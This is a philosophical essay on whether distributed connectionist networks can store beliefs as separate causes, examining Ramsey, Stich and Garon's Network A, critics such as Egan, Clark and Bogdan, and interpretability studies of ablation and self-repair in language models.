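Ramsey and colleagues built a small example network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, giving 68 weights and five biases. The input is a simple sentence such as "Dogs have fur", with eight units coding the animal and eight coding the property. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". They trained the network by backpropagation on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

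The trained network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training data. It accepted "Cats have legs", although it had learned only that dogs have legs, and it rejected "Cats have scales".

In one sense Network A plainly stores the information that dogs have fur. But every answer it gives depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which also contributes to answers about other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped produce a given answer. If Clouseau's memory were like this, it would make no sense to ask whether he used his belief about the train.

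They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network one could point to the addition. Here the weights differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. (They also argue that networks which all store "Dogs have fur" may have nothing else in common, which is a point about sharing a belief between systems.)

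This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after identical training. We should therefore expect widespread differences between two separately trained networks, and those differences don't show what the extra proposition contributed.

The choice of propositions causes another problem, which is visible in the codes for the properties.

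| Property | Input code | Active units | Animals that have it, in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | dogs |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | dogs, cats |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | fish |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | fish |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | fish |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | 3 | fish |

One rule gives the right answer for all 17 training propositions and both new ones. Dogs and cats have a property if its code has four or more active units, and fish have it if the code has fewer. Two hidden units would be enough to compute this rule.

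The existence of this rule complicates the example, whether or not the trained networks found it. A network that had learned the rule would be like the person who believes that there are eight planets and needs no separate state for the belief that there are fewer than nine. It would lack 16 separate states because it did not need to store 16 separate things, not because its items shared weights. A list of unrelated facts, such as people's telephone numbers, would have been a better test.

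Critics at the time also objected to the networks as models of memory. Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that they would scale up from a dozen or so propositions to hundreds of thousands. Large language models have since shown that networks can scale that far. Others pointed out that one can tell Henry where the keys are, whereas adding a proposition to Network A means training it again. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they did not have to defend the networks. Their thesis is a conditional, and a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so they "win by default" if the models turn out to be wrong. The logic is correct, but we would learn nothing about beliefs from a win of that kind. The argument is interesting only if networks of this sort have some chance of being accurate models of human memory.

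### Could the separate states be there after all?

The more serious objection is that the network does store its propositions separately, but in a way that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues had addressed three versions of this objection.

The simplest reply to this argument is that a trained network may store separate beliefs in a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone reading through the memory would struggle to find the sentence. Each sentence is still stored separately, and someone who understood the system well enough could erase one without changing the others.

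Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to showing that a hidden code is impossible, and they accept that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They reply only that the critic has to show that such a code is likely, not just logically possible.

This concession turns the second premise into an empirical claim about trained networks. In 1990 the evidence for it was that nobody who looked at the weights could see any separate states. That is weak evidence, because items 1 and 2 in the matrix memory were also invisible in the weights, yet either could be erased cleanly. But the same matrix also divided into items A and B, so a critic who finds one way to divide the weights still has to show that it is the right one. A network with hidden units is also harder to take apart than a single matrix, because its output is not a sum of contributions from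 each stored item.

Researchers now look for such codes in much larger networks. Chalmers argues for a programme of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, partly because knowing a system's goals and what it believes about the world matters for safety. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that the usual methods, which match internal representations or circuits to states like beliefs and desires, are too fragile for this purpose. If this is right, a successful match is not enough to show that a network has a discrete code for its beliefs.

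In a second version of the objection, the belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). This is a point in a four-dimensional activation space, and if each proposition has its own point, the points are distinct.

The reply is that beliefs outlast activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they may not have thought about it in the past month. The network also has at most one activation pattern at any moment, so it could not hold thousands of beliefs at once if each belief were an activation pattern.

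The proposal does fail for this reason as an account of long-standing beliefs, but it does better as an account of beliefs in use. Egan sees no reason why both kinds should have the same explanation, and suggests a division between activations and weights much like the one Chalmers draws. She points out that classical models need a similar division, because they cannot store every belief separately either. A network limited to one pattern at a time can still represent several things at once, as when the neurons for green and for square are active together. A network that works in several steps also produces one pattern after another, so it might produce a pattern for the train but none for the hotel on the way to Clouseau's conclusion. Network A is unusually poorly suited to showing that difference, because it goes from input to output in a single pass through one hidden layer.

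In the third version, a belief can last even when its pattern is absent. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief that dogs have fur might be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives that proposition. Network A has this disposition all the time, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry.

Ramsey and colleagues accept that the dispositions last, but deny that they are discrete in the required sense. Suppose a network responds to the proposition that the butler is lying, and also has dispositions to respond to propositions about the train and the hotel. They see no way to interpret the claim that one of these two dispositions contributed to the response and the other did not, because the same weights and biases underlie all three. Critics have tried to supply an interpretation. Andy Clark proposed a counterfactual test, and Malcolm Forster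 and Eric Saidel designed a network as a counterexample.

This is the best of the three replies, because it relies on how weight superposition affects causes and would apply to networks much larger than Network A. But the concession about hidden codes could also weaken this reply more than the others. If someone found a way to separate the contributions of different stored items to a response, the dispositions would be separable.

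### Whether people assume so much

Other critics question the first premise rather than the claims about the networks. Egan favours what she calls a minimalist reading of common sense, on which people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour but assume nothing about what those causes are made of. On this reading, Network A could lack a separate part for each proposition and still have beliefs that cause things. Ramsey and colleagues move from "no identifiable part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing", and Egan finds no argument in their paper for that step. The conclusion would follow only if nothing spread out over a system could cause anything.

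She compares this to genetics, where a geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and treat the gene as a distinct unit, even if biochemistry has no use for treating that collection of molecules as a unit. The principle is plausible, but the example is poor. Biochemists had traced the disease to a change in one amino acid in haemoglobin decades before she wrote, and the gene has a definite place on a chromosome. Two voices in a room are a better example. Both move the same air, and no region of the air belongs to either, but it can still be true that one voice woke a sleeping baby and the other didn't.

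Her evidence about ordinary people comes from psychology. By the age of six or seven, children explain other people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but nothing suggests they have views on how the mind stores them. Adults largely agree about who believes what, but they disagree about what a belief is or have no idea. For everyday purposes, beliefs could be large-scale brain structures or "some sort of mysterious soulstuff".

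This evidence shows that people have no theory of how beliefs are stored, but a practice can depend on something its users have never considered. A shepherd can count sheep without a theory of what makes two sheep separate animals, but his counting would be pointless if they weren't separate. Similarly, if there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used, then something would have been different if he had used the other one. Under minimalism, the two beliefs don't need to be separate parts, but there must still be such a difference. Shared weights alone don't rule out that something in a network like A could make that difference.

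Minimalism requires more for having beliefs than behaving like a person. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. The robot's behaviour fits all the usual generalisations about belief and desire, but its own beliefs and desires do not cause what it does, and it may have none. If most apparent people were robots of this kind, the ordinary theory would be false. Discoveries about what goes on inside people could therefore refute the theory in principle, but the kind connectionists expect to make would not.

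Martin Davies, writing at about the same time, tried to find a stronger assumption in common sense. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies argued that we attribute both inferences to one underlying state, the person's grasp of the concept of a bachelor. Distributed networks often have no such common state. Smolensky accepted that the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have only a family resemblance. Egan replies that we do assume a common ability, but that the demand for a single inner state behind it comes from the classical computer model of the mind, which is so familiar to philosophers that they mistake it for common sense.

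Some philosophers think that even Egan attributes too much to ordinary people. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, distinguishes two senses of "cause". His niece confesses to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. This may mean only that she would not have confessed without the belief, or it may mean that the belief is a working part of the mechanism that produced the confession. Curry finds no good evidence that people ordinarily mean the second. On his reading, people who cite the belief are fitting the confession into a larger pattern in how the girl acts, thinks and feels.

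In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach argues that language makes beliefs look like separate objects. We understand other people as wholes, she says, but have to describe them in separate clauses. Someone who says "I have a migraine because it is windy" names a real cause without supposing that there is an object called windiness. We also never ask exactly how many beliefs a person has about something, which would be odd if we took beliefs to be countable. She offers this as a possible reading of ordinary talk, not an established one, and thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that such talk commits us to separate inner objects.

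In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan raises a dilemma for the first premise. If propositional modularity means only that something in the head implements beliefs, then people assume it, but no discovery about networks could conflict with it. If it means that the machinery of the mind is divided up the way our descriptions of beliefs are, then networks could refute it, but there is no good reason to think that people assume it.

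He looks for such a reason in three places. The first is the concept of a thinker, which seems to require only the ability to solve problems and choose means to ends. The second is introspection. His own spontaneous thinking consists mostly of loose associations and half-formed ideas, which would strongly favor connectionism if they were evidence about the mind's machinery. The third is the way we attribute beliefs. He can say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child or a chimpanzee and has no sentence for it. He can also say either that a woman sees a boat or that she sees that it is a boat, and nobody infers from the two wordings that she has two visual systems.

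These examples work best against a stronger thesis than the one in the first premise. Bogdan thinks eliminativists should say that beliefs have inner parts corresponding to the words in a sentence, and much of his argument targets that claim. The cases of Henry and Clouseau, however, involve only whole beliefs. Being able to describe one act of seeing in two ways does not show whether Clouseau's belief about the train can be active while his belief about the hotel is idle. Bogdan maintains that his conclusions hold for whole beliefs too, but he claims only that his opponents have not made their case.

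William Ramsey has since replied to a related objection, that talk about beliefs is not a theory at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he argues that eliminativism doesn't need it to be a theory. Our concept of belief only has to include some requirements that nothing comes close to meeting. For example, nobody uses cherubs in scientific explanations, but that is no reason to think cherubs might exist. The point is fair, but it leaves open what the concept of belief requires. If it requires only some difference between a belief in use and an idle one, a network with shared weights might still meet that requirement.

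### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

If both premises are true and human memory works like Network A, then people are wrong to think that beliefs are functionally discrete. Showing that there are no beliefs would take a further step, because people can be wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy, for example, was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets he described were real.

Ramsey and colleagues called a change of theory ontologically conservative if the old entities survive in the new theory, as the planets did, and ontologically radical if they disappear, as phlogiston did. They had no general rule for telling the two apart. They proposed asking whether the new theory contains anything that could be identified with the old entities or is too deeply different, and they admitted that the answer would be a judgement call.

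A year later one of them, Stich, had changed his mind about whether there was anything to judge. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he asks how one could infer "there are no beliefs" from "common sense makes many false claims about beliefs". The inference needs a theory of reference, which explains what makes a word stand for something in the world.

On a simple description theory, a word stands for whatever fits all or nearly all of what people say about it. If hardly anything people say about beliefs is true, then "belief" stands for nothing. But a strict version of this theory rules out far too much. Every current theory probably contains a few errors, so nothing that current theories describe would exist either.

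On a causal-historical theory, what a word refers to depends on how it entered the language and passed from speaker to speaker. If the biblical story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a man who never met a great fish, "Jonah" still refers to that man. William Lycan applied this approach to belief. He expected "belief" to turn out to name some kind of information-bearing inner state, even if that state has only a few of the properties people give it. On such a view, if we discovered that beliefs are not discrete, we would have learned something about beliefs. The 1990 paper objected that Lycan's view is too generous, since by the same reasoning phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. It suggested that the right theory must lie somewhere in between.

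Stich withdraws that reply. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, so in his view a theory of reference can only describe the unspoken rules behind those intuitions. He doubts that the rules cover cases of serious error. He suggests imagining that the claims of a theory one accepts turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each stage whether the theory's central term still refers to anything. Most people he has tried this on no longer have a clear intuition once the errors become serious. If the rules don't cover such cases, and common sense is as wrong about beliefs as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

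He adds that the answer would not matter much even if there were one. The causal chains that link "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks have little in common except that we find them all intuitively acceptable. One could define many slightly different relations between words and things, and on some of these "believes that dogs have fur" would refer to many people. He sees no reason to care that it refers to nobody on the one relation that happens to match our intuitions.

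The argument about indeterminacy rests on an empirical claim for which Stich admits he lacks the data. It also applies less well to some cases than others, since few people hesitate to say that witches don't exist. The size of the error matters, and this weakens the 1990 argument. Even if its description of Network A is entirely true, the network has lasting states that carry information about dogs and cats and guide its answers. It lacks only the division into separate items. This looks more like being wrong about the nature of beliefs than like believing in phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Ramsey's later position would make the two cases more alike. In 2007, as he reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that networks of this sort contain no inner representations at all, so they would lack much more than discreteness.

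Stich's doubt is as much a problem for those who insist that beliefs exist as for eliminativists, because both assume that the question of whether beliefs exist has an answer. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski write in *Unreal Beliefs* that hardly anyone now defends the radical eliminativism of the 1980s. The second premise does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because whether Network A has separable states for its propositions depends on its 68 weights and five biases, not on what the word "belief" refers to.

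## Whether one stored item can be singled out as a cause

If the same weights store Clouseau's belief about the train and his belief about the hotel, Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one belief led to his conclusion while the other played no part in it. Their reasoning relies on the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. Forster and Saidel (1994) set out to refute this inference in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*.

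Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, was a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though no part of the network is used for that representation alone. But adding and deleting test whether a representation can be changed individually, while the inference is about whether it can be a cause individually. The matrix memory with eight weights is small enough to check the inference directly.

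### Clouseau in eight weights

Let item 1 be the belief about the train and item 2 the belief about the hotel. The key $x_1$ stands for the thought of the morning train, and $x_2$ for the thought of the hotel. The two items' outputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each puts a 1 on the first output unit. Suppose that a value above 0.5 on that unit means "the butler is lying".

When Clouseau thinks of the train, the memory receives $x_1$. Since the two keys are at right angles, the train belief supplies the whole output, (1, 1), and the hotel belief adds (0, 0). When he thinks of the hotel instead, the hotel belief supplies the whole output and the train belief adds (0, 0). Although the two beliefs share all eight weights, only one of them produces the conclusion in each case, because what each belief contributes depends on the cue as well as on the weights.

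The zero for the hotel belief is a sum of nonzero amounts. Storing that belief added ½, −½, ½ and −½ to the weights into the first output unit, and with $x_1$ as the cue, all four amounts enter the sum and cancel. The inference is therefore true if "causally active" means only that an item's weights take part in the calculation, but false if it means that the item makes a difference to the output. On the first reading, the inference doesn't conflict with what people assume about Clouseau.

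Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no part of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. A similar objection has some force here. The two episodes differ in their cues, and two cues at right angles are as separate as two units, since one can rotate the axes so that each cue lies along its own axis. The weights, which the beliefs do share, are the same in both episodes. But the original argument was about whether one stored item can play a causal role while another does not, and separable contributions are enough for that. The contributions are also partly separable when cues overlap. The key $x_3$ brought back half of each output, so in that case each belief's causal role can be given as a proportion.

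I think a more serious problem comes from the other way of dividing the same matrix, into items A and B.

That division assigns A all the weights leading to the first output unit and B all the weights leading to the second. A produces the 1 on the first unit whether the cue is $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the same item is responsible for the conclusion both times, and the question about the train and the hotel does not arise. We can use the arithmetic to single out a cause only after we have determined, on other grounds, which items the memory holds.

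Hidden units make it even harder to divide the response among stored items, because the response is no longer a sum of their contributions. If a unit responds only when its input reaches 0.5, and two items each contribute 0.3, the unit responds because of both, and neither item would have produced any response alone.

### Clark's counterfactual test

In *Radical Ascent* (1991), a symposium with Stich, Andy Clark proposed that one could identify the belief responsible for an action without dividing up the network. Clark accepted that it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a part in a particular episode, and that the question typically has an answer. Stich, following Clark, calls this the principle of individual efficacy. Clark denied that it requires a separate inner state for each belief. On his test, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted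 without it.

Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. This counterfactual test agrees with common sense about which belief caused the call, however "inextricably mushy" the storage may be.

To apply the test to a network, we have to say what the network would have been like without the belief. In the matrix memory, we subtract an outer product. For Network A there are several candidates, such as a network trained from the same starting weights on the other 15 propositions, or the finished network trained further until it rejects that proposition. These could differ in many weights and might give different answers. In ordinary talk, we avoid the difficulty by choosing a familiar way of lacking the belief. In his own version of the example,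 Stich asks what he would have done if he hadn't *seen* the crash.

Stich's objection applies to people as much as to networks. Suppose that the train belief alone led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might well have recalled that the hotel was closed and still concluded that the butler was lying. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the train belief was not a cause. The test gives the same result if the hotel belief alone was responsible, or if both were, so it can't tell these cases apart. Stich adds that people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

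He calls all such cases overdetermined. A separate word, preemption, is useful for cases where one cause produces the effect and a backup is not used. "Overdetermination" can then be kept for cases where two sufficient causes both operate. The matrix memory can show either. If a system presents $x_1$ and tries $x_2$ only when it gets no answer, the hotel belief is a backup. If it presents both keys at once, the first output unit receives 2, and erasing either belief still leaves it at 1.

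The philosopher David Lewis, the usual source for counterfactual tests, knew that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two ways he revised his account to allow for this. The first counts C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences links them. Clouseau's conclusion may depend on his thinking about the train, and that thought may depend on his belief about the train, even if the conclusion does not depend on the belief. This works only if, once he was thinking about the train, the hotel belief could no longer have led him to the conclusion instead. The second counts C as a cause of E if C influences how or when E occurs. Without the train belief, Clouseau might have reached his conclusion a few seconds later.

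If we trace causes through chains of dependence, we can also count too many things as causes. In an example Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

Clark soon changed his position. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark's next book rejects the idea that common sense needs beliefs to be "straightforwardly causally potent". Rejecting this idea removes the need for a test, but it also gives up the intuition that made Clouseau's case interesting, that one of his beliefs may have been causally inactive.

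### Compensation in language models

Experimenters who remove parts of a language model meet the same difficulty. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters (weights and biases) as it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. In a model of this type, attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and they alternate with layers of ordinary hidden units. Every layer adds its output to a running total:

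$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Here $z^l$ is the total after layer $l$, $a^l$ comes from the attention layer, and $m^l$ comes from the hidden units. A final step turns the total into a score for each possible next token.

A layer's importance can be measured in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own addition contributes to the answer's score. The total effect is how far the score falls when experimenters ablate the layer, meaning they remove or replace its output. McGrath and colleagues replaced it with outputs the layer had produced for 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation should also disturb later layers that rely on the missing output.

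Later layers compensated for part of what ablation removed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. If a layer contributes 3 points directly and a later layer adds 2 extra points when the first is removed, ablating the first lowers the total by only 1 point. The model had not been trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backups.

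*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports such self-repair in several families of models after the ablation of single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. The paper identifies two mechanisms. The first is in the final step, which divides the running total by its overall size, so removing one contribution can shrink the divisor and enlarge all the other contributions. The second involves a few neurons that normally cancel part of what a head adds, but cancel less when the head adds nothing. Neither mechanism looks much like a person recalling a second belief.

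This matters for the comparison with Clouseau. A shopkeeper who pays a fifth of her takings in rent loses only £80 of income when sales fall by £100, but the landlord has not come to her rescue. The rent was reducing her income all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is of this kind. They describe the response of a later component $r$ by

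$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the intervention, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the component's effect without it, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. The slope is there before anyone ablates anything, and its sign determines whether the component counteracts the removed signal or reinforces it. On a task about factual verdicts in four models, 68 of 81 downstream directions followed this law.

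If they are right, much of what looks like preemption in language models is an opposing effect that was already operating. But thirteen of the directions did not fit this explanation, and a single task is limited evidence for a general one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes the same phenomenon in terms closer to Stich's. Its method removes the main circuit for a task (the components that normally produce the behaviour), then looks for previously weak components that have become causally important. It found them in several architectures, and concludes that no single circuit taken from the intact model explains a model that repairs itself.

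The two accounts may partly describe the same components, since a component with a small effect of its own and a steep slope would also look weak until the main circuit was removed. Ablations of different sizes could help separate the accounts. A counterweight should respond in proportion to even the smallest ablation, whereas a backup triggered by failure should respond little at first and then sharply.

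### Freezing the backup

One way to deal with preemption is to remove the suspected cause and prevent the backup from reacting. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a formal theory that uses partial interventions of this general kind, which change some variables and leave a chosen set of others undisturbed. For Clouseau, one would remove the train belief while keeping the hotel belief doing only what it was doing at the time.

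| What happened | Remove the train belief | Remove the train belief, freeze the hotel belief | Remove the hotel belief, freeze the train belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the train belief operated | Still concludes | Does not conclude | Still concludes |
| Only the hotel belief operated | Still concludes | Still concludes | Does not conclude |
| Both operated, each sufficient | Still concludes | Still concludes | Still concludes |

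Ordinary removal gives the same result in every row, assuming that the idle belief would have become active. Freezing gives a different pattern for each row. In a language model, the direct effect is an extreme case of freezing, in which one freezes everything except the direct path from a component to the output. It measures what layer 18 contributed to "baseball" on that occasion, while the total effect measures how well the model would have performed without that layer.

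Removing components together can show whether there was a backup. If the conclusion survives the loss of either belief but not of both, each was sufficient in the other's absence. This doesn't show whether the backup was active or idle in the original episode. Experimenters also need some idea of which components to test together, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples.

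Which features count as causes also depends on the effect being explained. Mueller re-examined a circuit from a small language model that continues numbered lists. The original analysis kept only features that influenced the next token, and it showed nothing leading into the feature for "the next item in a sequence". When Mueller treated that feature's activation as the effect to be explained, a chain appeared, from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences to features for increasing sequences.

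Freezing puts a network into combinations of states that it may never reach by itself, and the result depends on what replaces the missing activation. Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero as a poor choice unless it is the component's normal resting value. McGrath and colleagues found that different replacement prompts gave very different results, so they averaged over several.

A more basic limitation for stored items is that one can only freeze what one can identify. An attention layer is a separate part of the model, but it serves many facts, so showing that layer 18 helped to produce "baseball" does not show that a stored fact about Honus Wagner did. Interventions on learned features aim at smaller targets. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a general account of when a system computes over representations,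 based on whether a simple causal model matches the system's causal structure.

For Clouseau, such a model might have one variable for the train, one for the hotel and one for the conclusion. Researchers would look for a state in the network that matches each variable, possibly a direction spread over many neurons. They would then replace that state with its value from another run and check that the output changes as the simple model predicts. This test allows a distributed vehicle to be a cause in its own right. But it tests a proposed list of variables, and in the matrix memory both lists pass, because subtracting either item 1 or item A has exactly the effect predicted for that item.

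### Traces of remembered events

Philosophers of memory face a version of this problem. In 1966, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory, which is about memory for particular events. As Michaelian and Robins summarize it, a person who remembers an event must represent it now and have experienced it in the past. The experience must also have left a state in the person, called a memory trace, that helps to produce the present representation.

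Martin and Deutscher wanted to distinguish remembering from relearning. Suppose a woman finds her old journals, reads about a holiday she had not thought of for decades, and can then describe it. The journals may have revived her memory or taught her about the holiday again. On the causal theory, the difference is whether a trace from the holiday itself contributes to her description.

The trace must also have the right content. Martin and Deutscher imagine someone who is hypnotised at an event and accepts any suggestion afterwards. If people later tell him about that event, he will represent it correctly, and the event produced the state that makes him do so. But that state is only suggestibility, which does not represent what happened.

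Overdetermination also arises here. Sven Bernecker's later version of the theory requires that the person would not now represent the event if they had not represented it when it happened. A man may remember a childhood flood and also have a brother who tells the story every Christmas. Without his own experience, he would have learned the same facts from his brother, so he fails the condition even if he remembers the flood well. Bernecker also requires that no other sufficient condition has preempted the trace, but the counterfactual clause still excludes this man.

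Sarah Robins has argued that the theory cannot accept traces stored in superposition, although Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian both say that traces are stored this way. Her example is a person who goes to many parties. Each party strengthens links between features such as "party", "wine" and "restaurant", and later events change the same links. When the person recalls wine at a certain party, there is no way to tell which occasion is responsible for the link. The trace therefore lacks its own causal history, which was supposed to distinguish remembering from relearning.

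Sutton and O'Brien maintain in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory* that distributed traces with content are compatible with a causal theory on which people construct memories when they recall them. Showing that these traces have content would not answer Robins, who accepts that distributed traces represent events and whose only objection is that they lack separate histories.

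Her argument better supports the claim that the separate histories can't be recovered from the finished network than the claim that they don't exist. Suppose that an experience adds an association to a matrix memory at strength 1, which fades to 0.2, and that reading a journal then adds 0.8 of the same association. The weights contain only the total, but a fifth of it comes from the experience. If recall needs a strength of 0.5, the journal alone would have been enough, but the experience alone would not. If each had contributed 0.3, recall would have needed both. The causal theory is meant to distinguish remembering from relearning, but in these cases the experience's causal contribution is a matter of degree.

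Singling out one stored item as a cause is even harder in networks trained by backpropagation. Their final weights are still the starting weights plus all the adjustments, so each experience has made a definite change. But each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment, and so on earlier adjustments. Without one particular party, the network would have learned something slightly different from every later party, so subtracting that party's adjustment from the final weights would not show what the network would have been like without it.

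## Whether weights have contents, and whether two networks can share one

William Ramsey argued in 1997 that if nobody can separate what each experience contributed to a network's weights, the weights may not represent anything in particular. In a classical program, separate structures encode the commands for separate steps, so it helps to say what each structure stands for. In a trained network, some weights may contribute more than others to a given answer, but no weight encodes a particular command. Ramsey wrote that "all the system's know-how is superimposed on all the weights". He concluded that explaining how networks work doesn't require treating weights as representations. He recommended explaining networks as dynamical systems, whose changes follow equations that don't mention what any state stands for.

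Ramsey doesn't deny that weights cause a network's answers, or that training shaped them. A riverbed determines where the water goes, and past floods shaped it, but we can explain the flow without saying the riverbed represents the floods. He challenges others to show what we would miss if we described weights the same way.

O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, try to meet this challenge. They define computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of the representations involved. The usual account of networks assigns contents only to the activation patterns, but the weights produce those patterns. Contents would then play no part in how a network gets from its input to its hidden layer.

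O'Brien and Opie's theory of content relies on structural resemblance, in which relations among the parts of a vehicle match relations among the things it represents. For example, the heights of a mercury column are ordered and spaced as temperatures are, although mercury itself is nothing like temperature. O'Brien and Opie had already explained the content of activation patterns this way, and they looked for a similar resemblance in the weights.

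### Weights with the shape of a colour

O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to sort coloured cards, all with nearly perfect accuracy. Each input was a spectrum, the amount of light a card reflects at 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, and the output was one of five colour names. When they compared the weights into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs of networks, the correlations were scattered around zero. Since networks with the same task had so little in common, O'Brien and Opie inferred that the weights probably had no simple relation to the task.

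This result would be expected even if all 20 networks had found the same solution. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect a network's answers, and three units can be ordered in six ways. If the units use the logistic function, a common activation function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit and adjusting the biases also leaves the answers unchanged. Together, these changes give 48 versions of one network. Reversing every sign in the hidden layer turns a correlation of 0.6 with another network into −0.6, so the average over all versions is zero.

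O'Brien and Opie then looked at what they call a fan-in, the list of weights into one hidden unit. They used an easier task, with about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and networks with 61 input units and three hidden units. In the example they present as typical, the first hidden unit's fan-in had roughly the shape of the mean blue spectrum, the second's had that of the mean red, and the third's had that of the mean green.

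The resemblance helps explain how the network works. A hidden unit's weighted sum is the dot product of the input with the fan-in, so for inputs of a given length the sum is largest when the two have the same shape, and the fan-in acts as a filter for spectra like itself. This is a good but limited answer to Ramsey, because it uses what the weights resemble to explain why they sort colours correctly.

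But one fan-in can't identify a colour by itself. Suppose there are only three wavelengths, the red filter is (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and the green filter is (0.3, 0.9, 0.3). A dark red card has the spectrum (0.1, 0.15, 0.45), and a bright green card has the same spectrum as the green filter. The red unit responds more strongly to the green card (0.60) than to the red one (0.47). The network can still sort the cards by comparing the two units, because the green unit gives 0.99 for the green card and 0.30 for the red one. A response therefore means "red" partly because of how the later weights use it.

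### Single items, and more classes than units

Each fan-in resembles a class of cards rather than a single card. If we stored 25 red spectra with the rule from the matrix memory, adding each one to the weights of a single output unit, those weights would be 25 times the spectra's mean. Countless other sets of 25 spectra have the same mean, so we couldn't tell from the weights which set was stored. A network trained by backpropagation doesn't follow this rule, but a fan-in shaped like an average has the same limitation, because no part of it belongs to a single card.

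But the classes do not share weights. Each colour has 61 of its own, so this layer is close to a local code. Ramsey's challenge was about know-how superimposed on all the weights, but O'Brien and Opie answer it with an example where the know-how for red, green and blue is mostly separate.

In *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that Opie and O'Brien supervised, Townsend (2023) tried the comparison on harder cases. With five colours and five hidden units, only some fan-ins resembled a mean spectrum. With two, three or four hidden units, none clearly did, and some had quite erratic shapes. A shortage of units can't be the whole explanation, because a network with 25 hidden units for the five colours showed no clear resemblance either.

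Townsend suggests that the average spectra may be spread over several fan-ins in complicated combinations. One could test this by measuring how well a weighted sum of the fan-ins reproduces each average. But a good fit would be weak evidence, because 25 varied fan-ins can reproduce many 61-point curves fairly closely, including curves unrelated to the task.

The matrix memory shows another problem with looking for contents in fan-ins. Its first output unit has the weights (1, 0, 1, 0), which point in the same direction as the key of item A and at 45 degrees to the keys of items 1 and 2. Judged by resemblance, the memory holds A and B, even if someone made it by storing items 1 and 2. Defenders of the method could accept this and say that the contents of weights depend on how the weights work now, not on their history. That would let them choose between the two lists, but the method favours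 whichever items line up with single units, so it will tend to miss items that a network stores in other directions.

### Contents that show in learning

Clark argues in *Superpositional connectionism* that superposed storage shows its effects mainly in learning and later training, which suggests another answer to Ramsey. Two networks may give the same answers now but respond differently to the same further training. If we know what each network has stored and which items overlap, we can predict which old answers the new training will disrupt. An account of the weights that leaves out their contents could in principle predict this too, but only by recalculating everything.

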